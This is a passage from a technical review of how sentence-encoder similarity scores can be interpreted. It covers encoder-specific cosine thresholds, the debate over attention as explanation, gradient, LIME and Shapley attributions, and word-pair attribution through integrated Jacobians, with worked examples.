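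Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged that 54% had the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above the cut-off. Cosines fell as frequency rose, even after Zhou and colleagues controlled for a word's number of senses, its part of speech and whether its form was the same in both sentences. The effect also appeared in a dataset that compared different words and had finer human ratings.

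Their explanation is geometric. They collected ten uses of each of 39,621 words and measured the smallest ball containing each word's ten vectors. More frequent words had larger balls (a correlation of 0.62). When a word's vectors are more spread out, fewer of them may fall within the angle that counts as similar. The researchers prove this only for a special case in two dimensions and conjecture that it holds in general. A simple correction for frequency raised the explained variance in human ratings only from 44.3% to 44.6%. The study measured single words, so it doesn't show how much of the effect remains after an encoder pools a whole sentence.

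### What a score of 0.8 means

A score of 0.8 is useful mainly in comparison with other scores from the same encoder. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, tested six common encoders on 1,379 pairs from the STS benchmark. All six put the pairs in roughly the same order as people did, but they used very different ranges of values. People gave 24.5% of the pairs a rating of at least 0.8 on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The results for four of the encoders were:

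| Encoder | Spearman correlation with human ratings | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Share of those pairs that people also rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

The encoder that ordered pairs best, e5-base-v2, was among the worst when its scores were compared with a fixed threshold. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating from 0.189 to 0.763, depending on the encoder.

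The temperature in the contrastive loss is one likely reason. E5's training used a temperature of 0.01. At that setting, a matching text that scores only 0.04 higher than an unrelated one makes the loss as small as a lead of 0.20 would at a temperature of 0.05. Pushing unrelated texts far down the scale therefore reduces the loss very little.

Similarity thresholds don't transfer between encoders. A program that merges texts scoring above 0.8 as duplicates may work well with one encoder and merge unrelated texts with another. Subtracting a constant from one encoder's scores doesn't solve the problem, because the difference between encoders varies from pair to pair. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) scored the definitions of 18,785 pairs of idioms with one encoder from OpenAI and one from the Qwen family. The average score was 0.67 with OpenAI's encoder and 0.78 with Qwen's, but some pairs scored higher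 with OpenAI's. A threshold of 0.716 kept 6,027 pairs with OpenAI's encoder and 14,108 with Qwen's.

Tacheny proposes calibrating each encoder by fitting a rising curve that maps its cosines to human ratings. Across encoders, 79% to 86% of new STS pairs with a calibrated score of at least 0.8 also had a human rating that high. On two datasets in which people had rated relatedness, the calibrated scores were too low, and for some encoders they were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines were. A calibrated score therefore estimates how people would rate a pair under one particular set of instructions.

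Calibration also keeps the order of the pairs, including any mistakes in it. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested encoders on expressions of measurement and went further than calibration by learning a new weight for each coordinate, but no model's rank correlation with the correct order exceeded 52 out of 100. Because calibration uses only the score, two pairs with the same cosine always get the same calibrated value, even if one pair differs only in a date and the other in who did what to whom.

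## What attention weights and word-importance maps leave out

Two pairs of texts can have the same cosine similarity for different reasons, and an obvious way to find those reasons is to look at the words. Before researchers developed methods specifically for similarity, they could do this with attention maps, which display weights the transformer already computes, or word-importance maps, which score each word by its effect on the output. Neither shows which word in one text a bi-encoder matched with which word in the other.

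### Attention inside a bi-encoder

For a single pair of tokens i and j, the softmax step gives the attention weight

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where q and k are the tokens' query and key vectors and the sum runs over all tokens m in the same text. An attention map draws these weights as lines or shades between words. A thick line from "drinks" to "milk" looks like a reason for something.

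In a bi-encoder, each attention weight connects tokens within the same text, so no weight connects "kitten" in one sentence with "cat" in the other. The weights inside the kitten sentence also stay the same whether the program compares it with "A cat slurps something" or with "Parliament passed the budget", so they can't explain why one score is high and the other low.

Combining the layers doesn't help. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes a standard technique called attention rollout. It averages each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, which stands for the input that the layer adds back in, and multiplies the results for all L layers:

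rollout = [(A⁽¹⁾ + I)/2] × [(A⁽²⁾ + I)/2] × … × [(A⁽ᴸ⁾ + I)/2]

The product estimates how much each final token vector draws on each input token, but all the matrices still come from a single text.

### The debate over attention as explanation

Even for a single text, researchers disagree about what attention weights explain. The experiments that started the debate used a simpler model than a transformer. In that model, a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, produced a contextual vector hₜ for each word. A single attention layer gave each vector a weight αₜ, and a classifier made its prediction from the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ.

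Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They ranked words by attention and by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On sentences from film reviews, the average τ was about 0.4, meaning the two rankings put roughly 70% of word pairs in the same order. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1.

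Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights, leaving the rest of the model as it was. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). For one negative film review, the prediction stayed the same when the emphasis moved from "waste" to "was". They found very different weights with nearly the same output for many texts in all their datasets. The main exception was the detection of diabetes in hospital discharge notes, where changing the weights did change positive predictions, probably because a few words are decisive.

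Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set individual attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the model's classification changed. Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the classification. They then removed weights one after another, ranked either by attention or by gradient, until the classification changed. In ten of the 16 models that contextualised their inputs, the gradient ranking required fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the documents.

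Contextualisation seems to be a large part of the problem. When Serrano and Smith trained models without it, attention identified important items about as well as gradients did, or better. Similarly, when Jain and Wallace used a network that processed each word separately, τ on the film reviews rose from about 0.4 to 0.69. A high weight on the vector at the position of "waste" is weak evidence about the word itself if that vector also carries information from the rest of the review, and sentence encoders contextualise their token vectors in every layer.

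Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the component that computes them and altered them separately for each text, and that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the original one false. Some of the datasets hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, giving all words equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

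Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, though the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. To test how informative the weights were, they used them to guide a simple network that processes each word without its context. The F1 scores of this network were:

| Weights used as a guide | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
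|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better guides than equal weights on all four datasets, so they contain information about which words matter for the task, but this does not show which words produced a given prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the alternative models are a reason for caution about treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. They defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations.

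In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) questioned why anyone would use attention to find which input words matter most to a prediction. Most of the studies had this goal, and saliency methods, which include gradients, are designed for it. These methods usually account for the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one step, often after the words have already mixed. Bastings and Filippova still consider attention's role inside a model worth studying for its own sake, but they see no good reason for a developer to prefer it for finding important words, since a gradient takes one more line of code and one backward pass through the network.

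### What the weights multiply

An attention weight is only half of what a token contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

Wⱽ and bⱽ turn a token's vector x into its value vector, and the layer then applies the matrix Wᴼ to produce f(x). A token with an attention weight of 0.8 and an f(x) of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08. A token with a weight of 0.2 and an f(x) of length 2 adds one of length 0.4, five times as long.

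Kobayashi and colleagues measured attention weights and the lengths of the f(x) vectors in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages, each made up of two consecutive paragraphs with a special separator token after each paragraph. Earlier studies had found that separators receive very large attention weights. But the separators' f(x) vectors were short, particularly where the weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the separators contributed little. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was close to zero.

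A likely reason is that softmax weights must add up to one. Even when a head detects nothing relevant for a token, its weight has to go somewhere, and weight placed on a separator with a short vector has little effect on the head's output. An attention map would still show a thick line to the separator.

Common words also had short f(x) vectors. A word's frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of f(x) but at only 0.06 with its attention weight, so attention maps don't show that BERT reduces the influence of frequent words. Multiplying each weight by the length of f(x) corrects for this, and in a translation system produced more accurate links between source and target words. The length still doesn't show whether a token's contribution raises or lowers the final output.

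The number of heads makes attention maps harder to read. The version of BERT in this study has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so every text produces 144 maps. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed individual heads. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important, and some that gave large weights to neighbouring tokens were among the least important.

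Attention weights can reveal little about a model's output. In an experiment in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a language model not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use it, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal, meaning that they show where a head takes information from, but how the model uses that information depends on later steps.

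### Cross-encoders

A cross-encoder does have an attention weight from "kitten" to "cat". A map of these weights looks much more like an explanation of similarity, but the objections still apply. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "cat" already contains information from "kitten" and every other word in both texts. The value vectors also still matter, since the passages Kobayashi and colleagues used were two paragraphs joined with separators, the same layout as a cross-encoder's input.

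Jain and Wallace also tested a task with two texts, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.36 to 0.42, about the same as for film reviews. But attention matters more to the output in tasks with two texts. Bastings and Filippova cite work in which equal attention weights made machine translation substantially worse, while random weights barely affected text classification.

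*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) also reports an attempt to train models with very different attention but similar predictions. The attempt worked for classification but failed for question answering and sentence inference, so attention may be tied more closely to the output when a model compares two texts. But one failed search doesn't prove that no such models exist, and the study used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, which are far simpler than a modern cross-encoder.

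Even a faithful account of a cross-encoder's attention would not explain a bi-encoder's score, because the two models may compute similar scores for the same pair in different ways.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Saliency methods can explain a bi-encoder's score if the user holds one text fixed. With text b fixed, the score depends only on text a:

f(a) = cos(e(a), e(b))

Here e(a) and e(b) are the embeddings of texts a and b. The method then assigns a number to every token in text a, and the user can swap the texts and repeat the procedure.

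The gradient of f with respect to a token's input vector measures how much the score changes when that vector changes very slightly. The dot product of the gradient and the vector is called "gradient × input". Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which the gradient measures, from saliency, which is the effect of the word actually present. The score may be very sensitive to changes at a position even if the word there contributes little to it.

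Gradients can also miss an important input. Suppose a model has one input x, and its output equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, although the input is the reason the output is 1 and not 0. This problem is called saturation.

Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), solves it by following the input along a straight line from an uninformative reference input r to the actual input x:

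IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + t(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ dt

In practice, a program averages the gradient over evenly spaced points on the line. In the example, with r = 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. For text, each i is one coordinate of one token's vector, and adding up the attributions of a token's coordinates gives the token's share.

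The attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the reference:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(r)

This property is called completeness, and gradient × input doesn't have it. For example, for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, gradient × input assigns 1 to each variable, for a total of 2, although the output is 1. Integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each, for a total of 1.

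### LIME and Shapley values

Other methods remove words and measure how the score changes. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one word at a time, so it needs one run of the model for each word, plus one for the full text. It can miss a word if another word in the text plays the same role. If a text contains both "kitten" and "kitty", removing just one may change the score very little.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes many random combinations of words. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present:

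f(z) ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. Versions closer to the original text count more in the fit. The weight wᵢ is the importance of word i. The explanation can be no more accurate than this linear approximation.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. If v(S) is the score when only the words in the set S are present, the share of word i among n words is

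φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of the other words. This is the average amount that word i adds to the score when the words arrive in random order. Suppose "kitten" alone gives a score of 0.3, "drinks" alone gives 0.1, both together give 0.8, and an empty text gives 0. "Kitten" adds 0.3 if it arrives first and 0.7 if it arrives second, so its share is 0.5. The share of "drinks" is the average of 0.1 and 0.5, or 0.3, and the two shares add up to 0.8.

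An exact calculation requires the score for every possible set of words, or more than a million runs for a text of 20 words. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, approximates the result with fewer runs.

### How the pairing gets lost

A word-importance map for each text still doesn't show how an encoder matched the two texts. Suppose a score of 1.0 for "Kitten drinks" and "Cat slurps" were exactly the sum of contributions from pairs of words. In one model, the contributions are:

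| | cat | slurps | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **kitten** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **drinks** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Column sum** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In another model, they are:

| | cat | slurps | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **kitten** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **drinks** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Column sum** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The first model matches animals with animals and actions with actions. The second matches an animal with an action, which would be a serious fault. But with one text fixed, a word's importance is the sum of its row or column, which is 0.5 for every word in both models. Leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients with a zero reference all give this result.

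If the four words are treated as one long input, Shapley values split each pair's 0.5 equally between its two words. Every word then gets 0.25 in both models, so the values still don't show which words are paired.

Word-importance maps leave more pair contributions undetermined when the texts are longer. For two four-word sentences, the maps supply eight numbers, but only seven are independent because both maps add up to the same total. This leaves nine of the 16 pair contributions undetermined. For texts of m and n words, (m − 1)(n − 1) contributions are undetermined.

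Changing both texts at once does reveal the difference. If a program removes "kitten" and "cat" together, the first model's score falls to 0.5 and the second's to 0. The contribution of that pair is

f(a, b) − f(a without kitten, b) − f(a, b without cat) + f(a without kitten, b without cat)

which gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 for the first model and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the second. Opitz and colleagues call methods of this kind second-order, and their primer covers two designed for bi-encoders, integrated Jacobians and BiLRP. A real encoder's score isn't a simple sum over word pairs, because of contextualisation and because cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the embeddings. That makes the pair contributions harder to define, but it doesn't give single-word maps the information they lack.

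### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A complete attribution divides the output exactly among the input features, and users often take it to show what would happen if the input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference is unreliable in general for methods that are both complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

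The theorems also require the reference to differ enough from the input to lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which is normally the case. The class of possible models must include many piecewise linear functions, as the class of neural networks of reasonable size does.

Under these conditions, a user who sees only the attribution can't do better than random guessing at questions such as whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. Whatever rule the user applies, the guaranteed rate of correct answers for models whose output rises and the guaranteed rate for those whose output falls add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves.

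For example, suppose a model has one feature, with input x = 1 and reference x = 0. One such model computes f(x) = x. Another computes g(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5 and g(x) = 3 − 2x after that. Both give 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in x from the input raises f and lowers g. Likewise, a positive attribution for "kitten" doesn't guarantee that replacing it with a slightly different word would lower the similarity score, and a word with zero attribution can still be relevant.

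These are worst-case results for a whole class of models, so they don't show that integrated gradients misleads users about any particular sentence encoder. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, but they didn't test text.

Despite the theorems, attributions remain a valid division of the difference between two outputs, and most methods describe a linear model correctly. For very small changes, the plain gradient gives the right answer, while complete and linear methods can still fail because they depend on the distant reference. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model many times to answer it. To find out whether a score depends on the animal in the kitten sentence, a user could replace "kitten" with fifty other animals and compare the scores. This takes little compute with a bi-encoder,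 since the other text needs encoding only once.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that, even for very simple functions, attributions to single features can fail to represent how a model's output depends on a group of correlated features, while attributions to whole groups can represent it. A pair of matching words, one from each text, is a small group of this kind.

### Reference inputs and disagreement between methods

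The result of integrated gradients also depends on the reference input. In the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the reference (0, 0) gave each input 0.5. The reference (0.5, 0) gives them 0.25 and 0.75, although the output at the reference is still 0 and the total is still 1. Both results satisfy completeness, so that property can't be used to choose between them.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black picture as the reference for images and a vector of zeros for text. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, use a sequence of padding tokens as long as the text they explain. Padding tokens normally fill up short texts to a common length.

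The choice of reference also affects how much of a similarity score integrated gradients can explain. If a padding reference scored 0.70 against the other text, which is the average for random pairs in E5-large, and the actual score were 0.82, integrated gradients would divide only the 0.12 difference among the words. The map would leave the remaining 0.70 unexplained.

A more basic difficulty is that references are often unlike anything in the training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that replacing a word with zeros or random tokens may therefore measure how a model reacts to strange inputs rather than what the word contributed. They also criticise gradients for measuring only the effect of tiny changes, when people want to know the effect of removing a word. They hide tokens during training so that the model learns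 to process missing words. This requires control over training, which someone explaining a finished encoder usually doesn't have.

Different methods can give different explanations of the same model. In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) examined a BERT model that classifies speech transcripts by whether the speaker has dementia. They took the ten words that were the strongest evidence for dementia according to integrated gradients, and the ten that were the strongest evidence against it, and compared the words' attributions with those from Partition SHAP. The rank correlation was only 0.362. The two methods agreed on whether a word counted for or against dementia in 11 of the 20 cases, about what chance would produce.

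Part of this disagreement may come from the setup, because the integrated gradients results were averaged over five training runs while the SHAP results came from one. Both methods highlighted similar kinds of words, such as "reach" and "cookie" from the picture the speakers were describing, and Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde note that disagreement alone doesn't prove either method unfaithful. But masking the words that integrated gradients ranked highest had little effect on the prediction. The study tested a single-input classifier on only 48 transcripts, so the figure of 0.362 can't be used as an estimate for sentence encoders.

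Tests of faithfulness don't settle which method to use, because different tests rank the methods differently. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) took attributions from a large translation model and built them into the attention mechanism of a smaller one, which learned to reproduce the large model's translations. Attention weights were among the most helpful attributions, ahead of integrated gradients and other gradient methods, and a variant of SHAP came last. This is close to the opposite of what Bastings and Filippova would recommend. The test may favour attention, since the smaller model receives every attribution as attention weights. It also measures how useful an attribution is for training another model rather than how well it shows what the original model computed.

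## How a similarity score is divided among pairs of words

To measure how much "kitten" and "cat" contribute as a pair, a program can remove each word on its own, then both together, and combine the three resulting scores with the original score. Integrated Jacobians, a method that Möller and colleagues introduced in 2023, start from the same combination. They gradually change both texts from uninformative reference inputs into the actual texts, rather than deleting words, and add up what each pair of tokens contributes along the way. This produces a word-pair attribution, which is a table with a row for each token of one text and a column for each token of the other.

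### From a double integral to a table of tokens

Let a and b be the token vectors of the two texts, each written out as one long list of numbers, and let r_a and r_b be the same for their reference inputs. The encoder e turns each list into an embedding. For now, the score is the plain dot product f(a, b) = e(a) · e(b). The method starts from

f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

The difference between a function's values at two points is the integral of its derivative between them. Using this fact once for each text turns the expression into

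Σᵢⱼ ∫∫ ∂²f(x, y)/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ dxᵢ dyⱼ

where x runs from r_a to a and y runs from r_b to b. The mixed second derivative measures how a small change in number i of one text alters the effect of a small change in number j of the other. It is zero for anything that depends on one text alone, so only interactions between the texts remain.

For most functions of two inputs, a program would have to evaluate this integral on a grid that combines every stage of one text with every stage of the other. A bi-encoder makes it much easier. Its score is a sum of products eₖ(x)eₖ(y) over the coordinates k of the embeddings, and neither factor depends on the other text. The mixed derivative is therefore

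∂²f(x, y)/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ = Σₖ ∂eₖ(x)/∂xᵢ × ∂eₖ(y)/∂yⱼ

and the double integral splits into products of single integrals, one for each text. With 50 stages per text, the program needs 100 evaluations instead of 2,500. This step fails for a cross-encoder, because there the vectors of each text depend on the other text.

Each single integral follows a straight line from the reference to the text, as in integrated gradients:

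Jᵃₖᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂eₖ(r_a + t(a − r_a))/∂xᵢ dt

The table of all partial derivatives of a function with several outputs is its Jacobian, so Jᵃ is an integrated Jacobian. With Jᵇ defined in the same way, the contribution of numbers i and j is

Aᵢⱼ = (a − r_a)ᵢ × [Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ Jᵇₖⱼ] × (b − r_b)ⱼ

If each text has ten tokens with 768 numbers per token, this matrix has about 59 million entries, and a single entry means nothing to a reader. But the entries are parts of a sum, so the program can add up all those that belong to the same pair of tokens, which leaves a ten-by-ten table.

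### Why the entries add up to the score

A small rearrangement makes the result easier to understand. For each token s of the first text, define a vector uₛ whose coordinate k is

uₛₖ = Σ Jᵃₖᵢ (a − r_a)ᵢ, summed over the numbers i that belong to token s

This is the token's share of the embedding. Define vₜ in the same way for each token t of the second text. The table entry for the two tokens is then just the dot product of their shares:

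Aₛₜ = uₛ · vₜ

Each coordinate of the shares is an ordinary integrated-gradients attribution of one embedding coordinate. By completeness, the shares of all tokens add up to e(a) − e(r_a), and those of the other text add up to e(b) − e(r_b). The sum of the whole table is therefore

Σₛₜ Aₛₜ = (e(a) − e(r_a)) · (e(b) − e(r_b))

If both references have an embedding of zero, the right-hand side is e(a) · e(b), which is the score.

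Take the texts "Kitten drinks" and "Cat slurps", and suppose that each token is a single number: 1 for "kitten", 2 for "drinks", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "slurps". A toy encoder outputs two coordinates, the product of a text's two numbers and the second number by itself. The embeddings are (2, 2) and (2, 1), and their dot product is 6. With zeros as the reference, integrated gradients split the product equally between the two words, and the other coordinate belongs entirely to the second word. The shares are (1, 0) for "kitten", (1, 2) for "drinks", (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "slurps", which gives this table:

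| | cat | slurps | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **kitten** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **drinks** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Column sum** | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The row sums are the word importances that integrated gradients would give if "Cat slurps" were held fixed. The score is then 2x₁x₂ + x₂, and integrated gradients assign 2 to "kitten" and 4 to "drinks". The same holds for any encoder whose reference has an embedding of zero, because a row sum is uₛ · e(b), which equals the integrated-gradients attribution of token s when text b is fixed. The table thus contains the word importances for both texts, and also shows how the score is divided among pairs of words, which the importances alone don't. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) derives second-order attributions more generally, by applying an attribution method twice, and shows how to recover the first-order attributions from them.

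Different tables can add up to the same correct total. If the reference for "kitten" in the toy example changes from 0 to 1 and the other references stay at 0, the reference text still has the embedding (0, 0), and the table still adds up to 6. But "kitten" no longer differs from its reference, so both entries in its row fall to 0, and the entries for "drinks" rise to 2 and 4. Möller and colleagues call their attributions "provably correct". This is true of the total, but the division among the pairs is correct only relative to a chosen reference and a straight path.

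### The missing zero

The proof requires references whose similarity score with every text is zero. Padding tokens don't generally meet this requirement, and an encoder that scales its embeddings to length one can never output a zero vector.

In 2023, Möller and colleagues solved this by subtracting the reference's embedding from every embedding, so that the reference itself moved to zero. They also replaced cosine similarity with the dot product, since a zero vector can't be scaled to length one. But subtracting a vector c from two embeddings x and y changes their dot product:

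(x − c) · (y − c) = x · y − x · c − c · y + c · c

The shifted encoder no longer gives the original scores, so the researchers had to train it further on the STS benchmark. The best shifted encoder reached a Spearman correlation of 85.9 with human ratings, against 87.6 for the same encoder trained without the shift. The loss varied widely among language models that had not already been trained as sentence encoders. The shift lowered the correlation from 86.3 to 85.1 for a model based on MPNet, but from 86.1 to 77.7 for one based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Another drawback of the dot product is that a text's similarity to itself need not be 1 or even the highest possible score.

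Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024), in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, offered two remedies. The exact variant keeps the shift and the extra training but brings back cosine similarity. They argue that a program evaluates only points near the reference, not the reference itself, so it never has to scale a zero vector. The calculation can therefore run, but this doesn't guarantee that the entries add up to the cosine, because an embedding scaled to length one doesn't shrink towards zero near the reference. Computing the table for the dot product and then dividing every entry by the lengths of the two final embeddings guarantees the right sum.

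The exact variant loses very little accuracy. Starting from the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, it reached a correlation of 87.5, compared with 87.8 for an encoder trained the same way without the shift, and the difference was not statistically significant. The original encoder, without training on the benchmark, reached 83.4. These figures cover only semantic textual similarity, so they don't show how the change would affect a search engine. An organisation that adopted the exact variant would have to recompute all its stored embeddings, and the explanations would apply to the new encoder, not the old one.

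### Explaining an unmodified encoder

The approximate variant uses the unmodified encoder with imperfect references. A padding sequence usually has a cosine near 0 with a real sentence, but two padding sequences have a cosine near 1. The four-term expression is then roughly f(a, b) − 0 − 0 + 1, so the entries add up to about the score plus one.

One of the paper's examples compares "Outside in the yard, the kitten is chased by the dog" with "The dog is running after the cat in the garden". The encoder gave the pair a score of 0.703. The sentences scored 0.030 and 0.051 with the references, and the references scored 0.987 with each other. The table's total should therefore be

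0.703 − 0.030 − 0.051 + 0.987 = 1.609

More than half of this total comes from the references, and the table does not show which entries contain this surplus. Subtracting the same amount from every entry would correct the sum, but there is no reason to think the surplus is spread evenly.

Möller and colleagues measured the reference terms for the whole STS test set. About 86% of the cosines between a sentence and its padding reference were between −0.1 and 0.1. The cosine between the two references was below 0.9 for only 6.7% of pairs. A user can compute these terms for any pair before trusting its table, and should with a new encoder. If the cosine between padding and each text were 0.70, the average for random texts in E5-large, then for a pair with a score of 0.82 the table's entries would add up to only 0.82 − 0.70 − 0.70 + 1 = 0.42.

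To measure the effect of the imperfect references, the researchers compared approximate tables with those of the exact variant, using two identically trained encoders. At layer 11, the second-to-last set of token vectors, the average rank correlation between the two tables was 0.81 for text pairs with a similarity score above 0.75. For text pairs scoring above 0.5, it was 0.60 at layer 10 and 0.40 at layer 9. The lower cut-off may explain part of the drop from 0.81, since agreement at layer 11 rose with the similarity score. The tables showed no useful agreement for dissimilar texts.

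Rank correlation gives as much weight to the order of tiny entries as to that of large ones, and the tiny entries may be mostly noise. The largest entries agreed better. The two lists of the ten largest entries had about nine pairs in common at layer 11 and seven or eight at layer 8, which corresponds to overlaps of 0.83 and 0.60 (shared pairs divided by distinct pairs across both lists). The approximation may be somewhat better than these figures suggest, because the comparison can't separate the effect of the references from differences between the two trained encoders. Möller and colleagues recommend the approximation for a first look at an encoder and the exact variant when an explanation has to be reliable.

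In both variants, a negative entry may only offset exaggerated matches elsewhere in the table, rather than indicate a mismatch between two words. In some tables, the positive entries alone added up to more than the highest possible total, and negative entries had to cancel the excess. This happened more often with the unmodified encoder.

The derivation also works when the two encoders differ. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extends it to CLIP, a family of models that compare a text with an image. Each entry then corresponds to a token and a small square patch of the image, and the references are padding tokens and a black picture. The paper treats all three reference terms as close to zero. That is more plausible here than for two texts, because a black picture and a row of padding need not have similar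 embeddings. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses this version to find which parts of a sentence and an image match.

### How many steps the integral needs

A program can't compute the integrals exactly, so it averages the derivatives at N evenly spaced points on the line. In the exact variant, the difference between the table's total and the score shows how large the numerical error is. Möller and colleagues measured it in 2023 for two encoders with twelve layers:

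| Encoder | Layer explained | Steps | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on all-mpnet-base-v2 | 9 | 50 | 0.005 |
| Based on all-mpnet-base-v2 | 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Based on all-mpnet-base-v2 | Below 7 | 2,500 | Not yet converging |
| Based on RoBERTa | Input | 2,500 | 0.01 |

The limit of 2,500 steps came from the hardware and software used. The error always approaches zero with enough steps, but the number needed varies greatly, even between encoders of the same depth. A small error shows only that the total is about right, because errors in individual entries can cancel out.

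Using a single step takes little compute but is inaccurate. Moeller and colleagues show that one step with zeros as the references turns integrated Jacobians into an earlier method, Interaction-CAM, which multiplies each input by the encoder's derivatives at that input alone. Interaction-CAM did worse than the full method in their tests on CLIP.

### Why layer 9 does not consist of words

Because early layers need so many steps, Möller and colleagues explained most scores at layer 9. They treated the token vectors from layer 9 as the inputs a and b, and the rest of the encoder as the function e. The resulting table divides the score correctly among these vectors. Its rows and columns are labelled with words such as "kitten" and "drinks", but each vector has already been through nine rounds of contextualisation. The entry for "drinks" and "slurps" therefore gives the contribution of whatever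 the encoder has stored at those two positions, which may include information about the kitten and the cat.

In the extreme case where an encoder keeps only the start token's vector as the embedding, attributing the score to the last layer gives the whole score to the pair of start tokens and zero to every other pair. The resulting table is complete and has no numerical error, but it doesn't show which words mattered.

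The choice of layer also changes the explanation in encoders that average their token vectors. In the 2023 study, 38% of the entries at layer 11 were negative, while 95% of those at the output were positive. In one pair of texts, the word "poorly" lowered the score according to the tables for layers 7 and 11, but not the one for the output.

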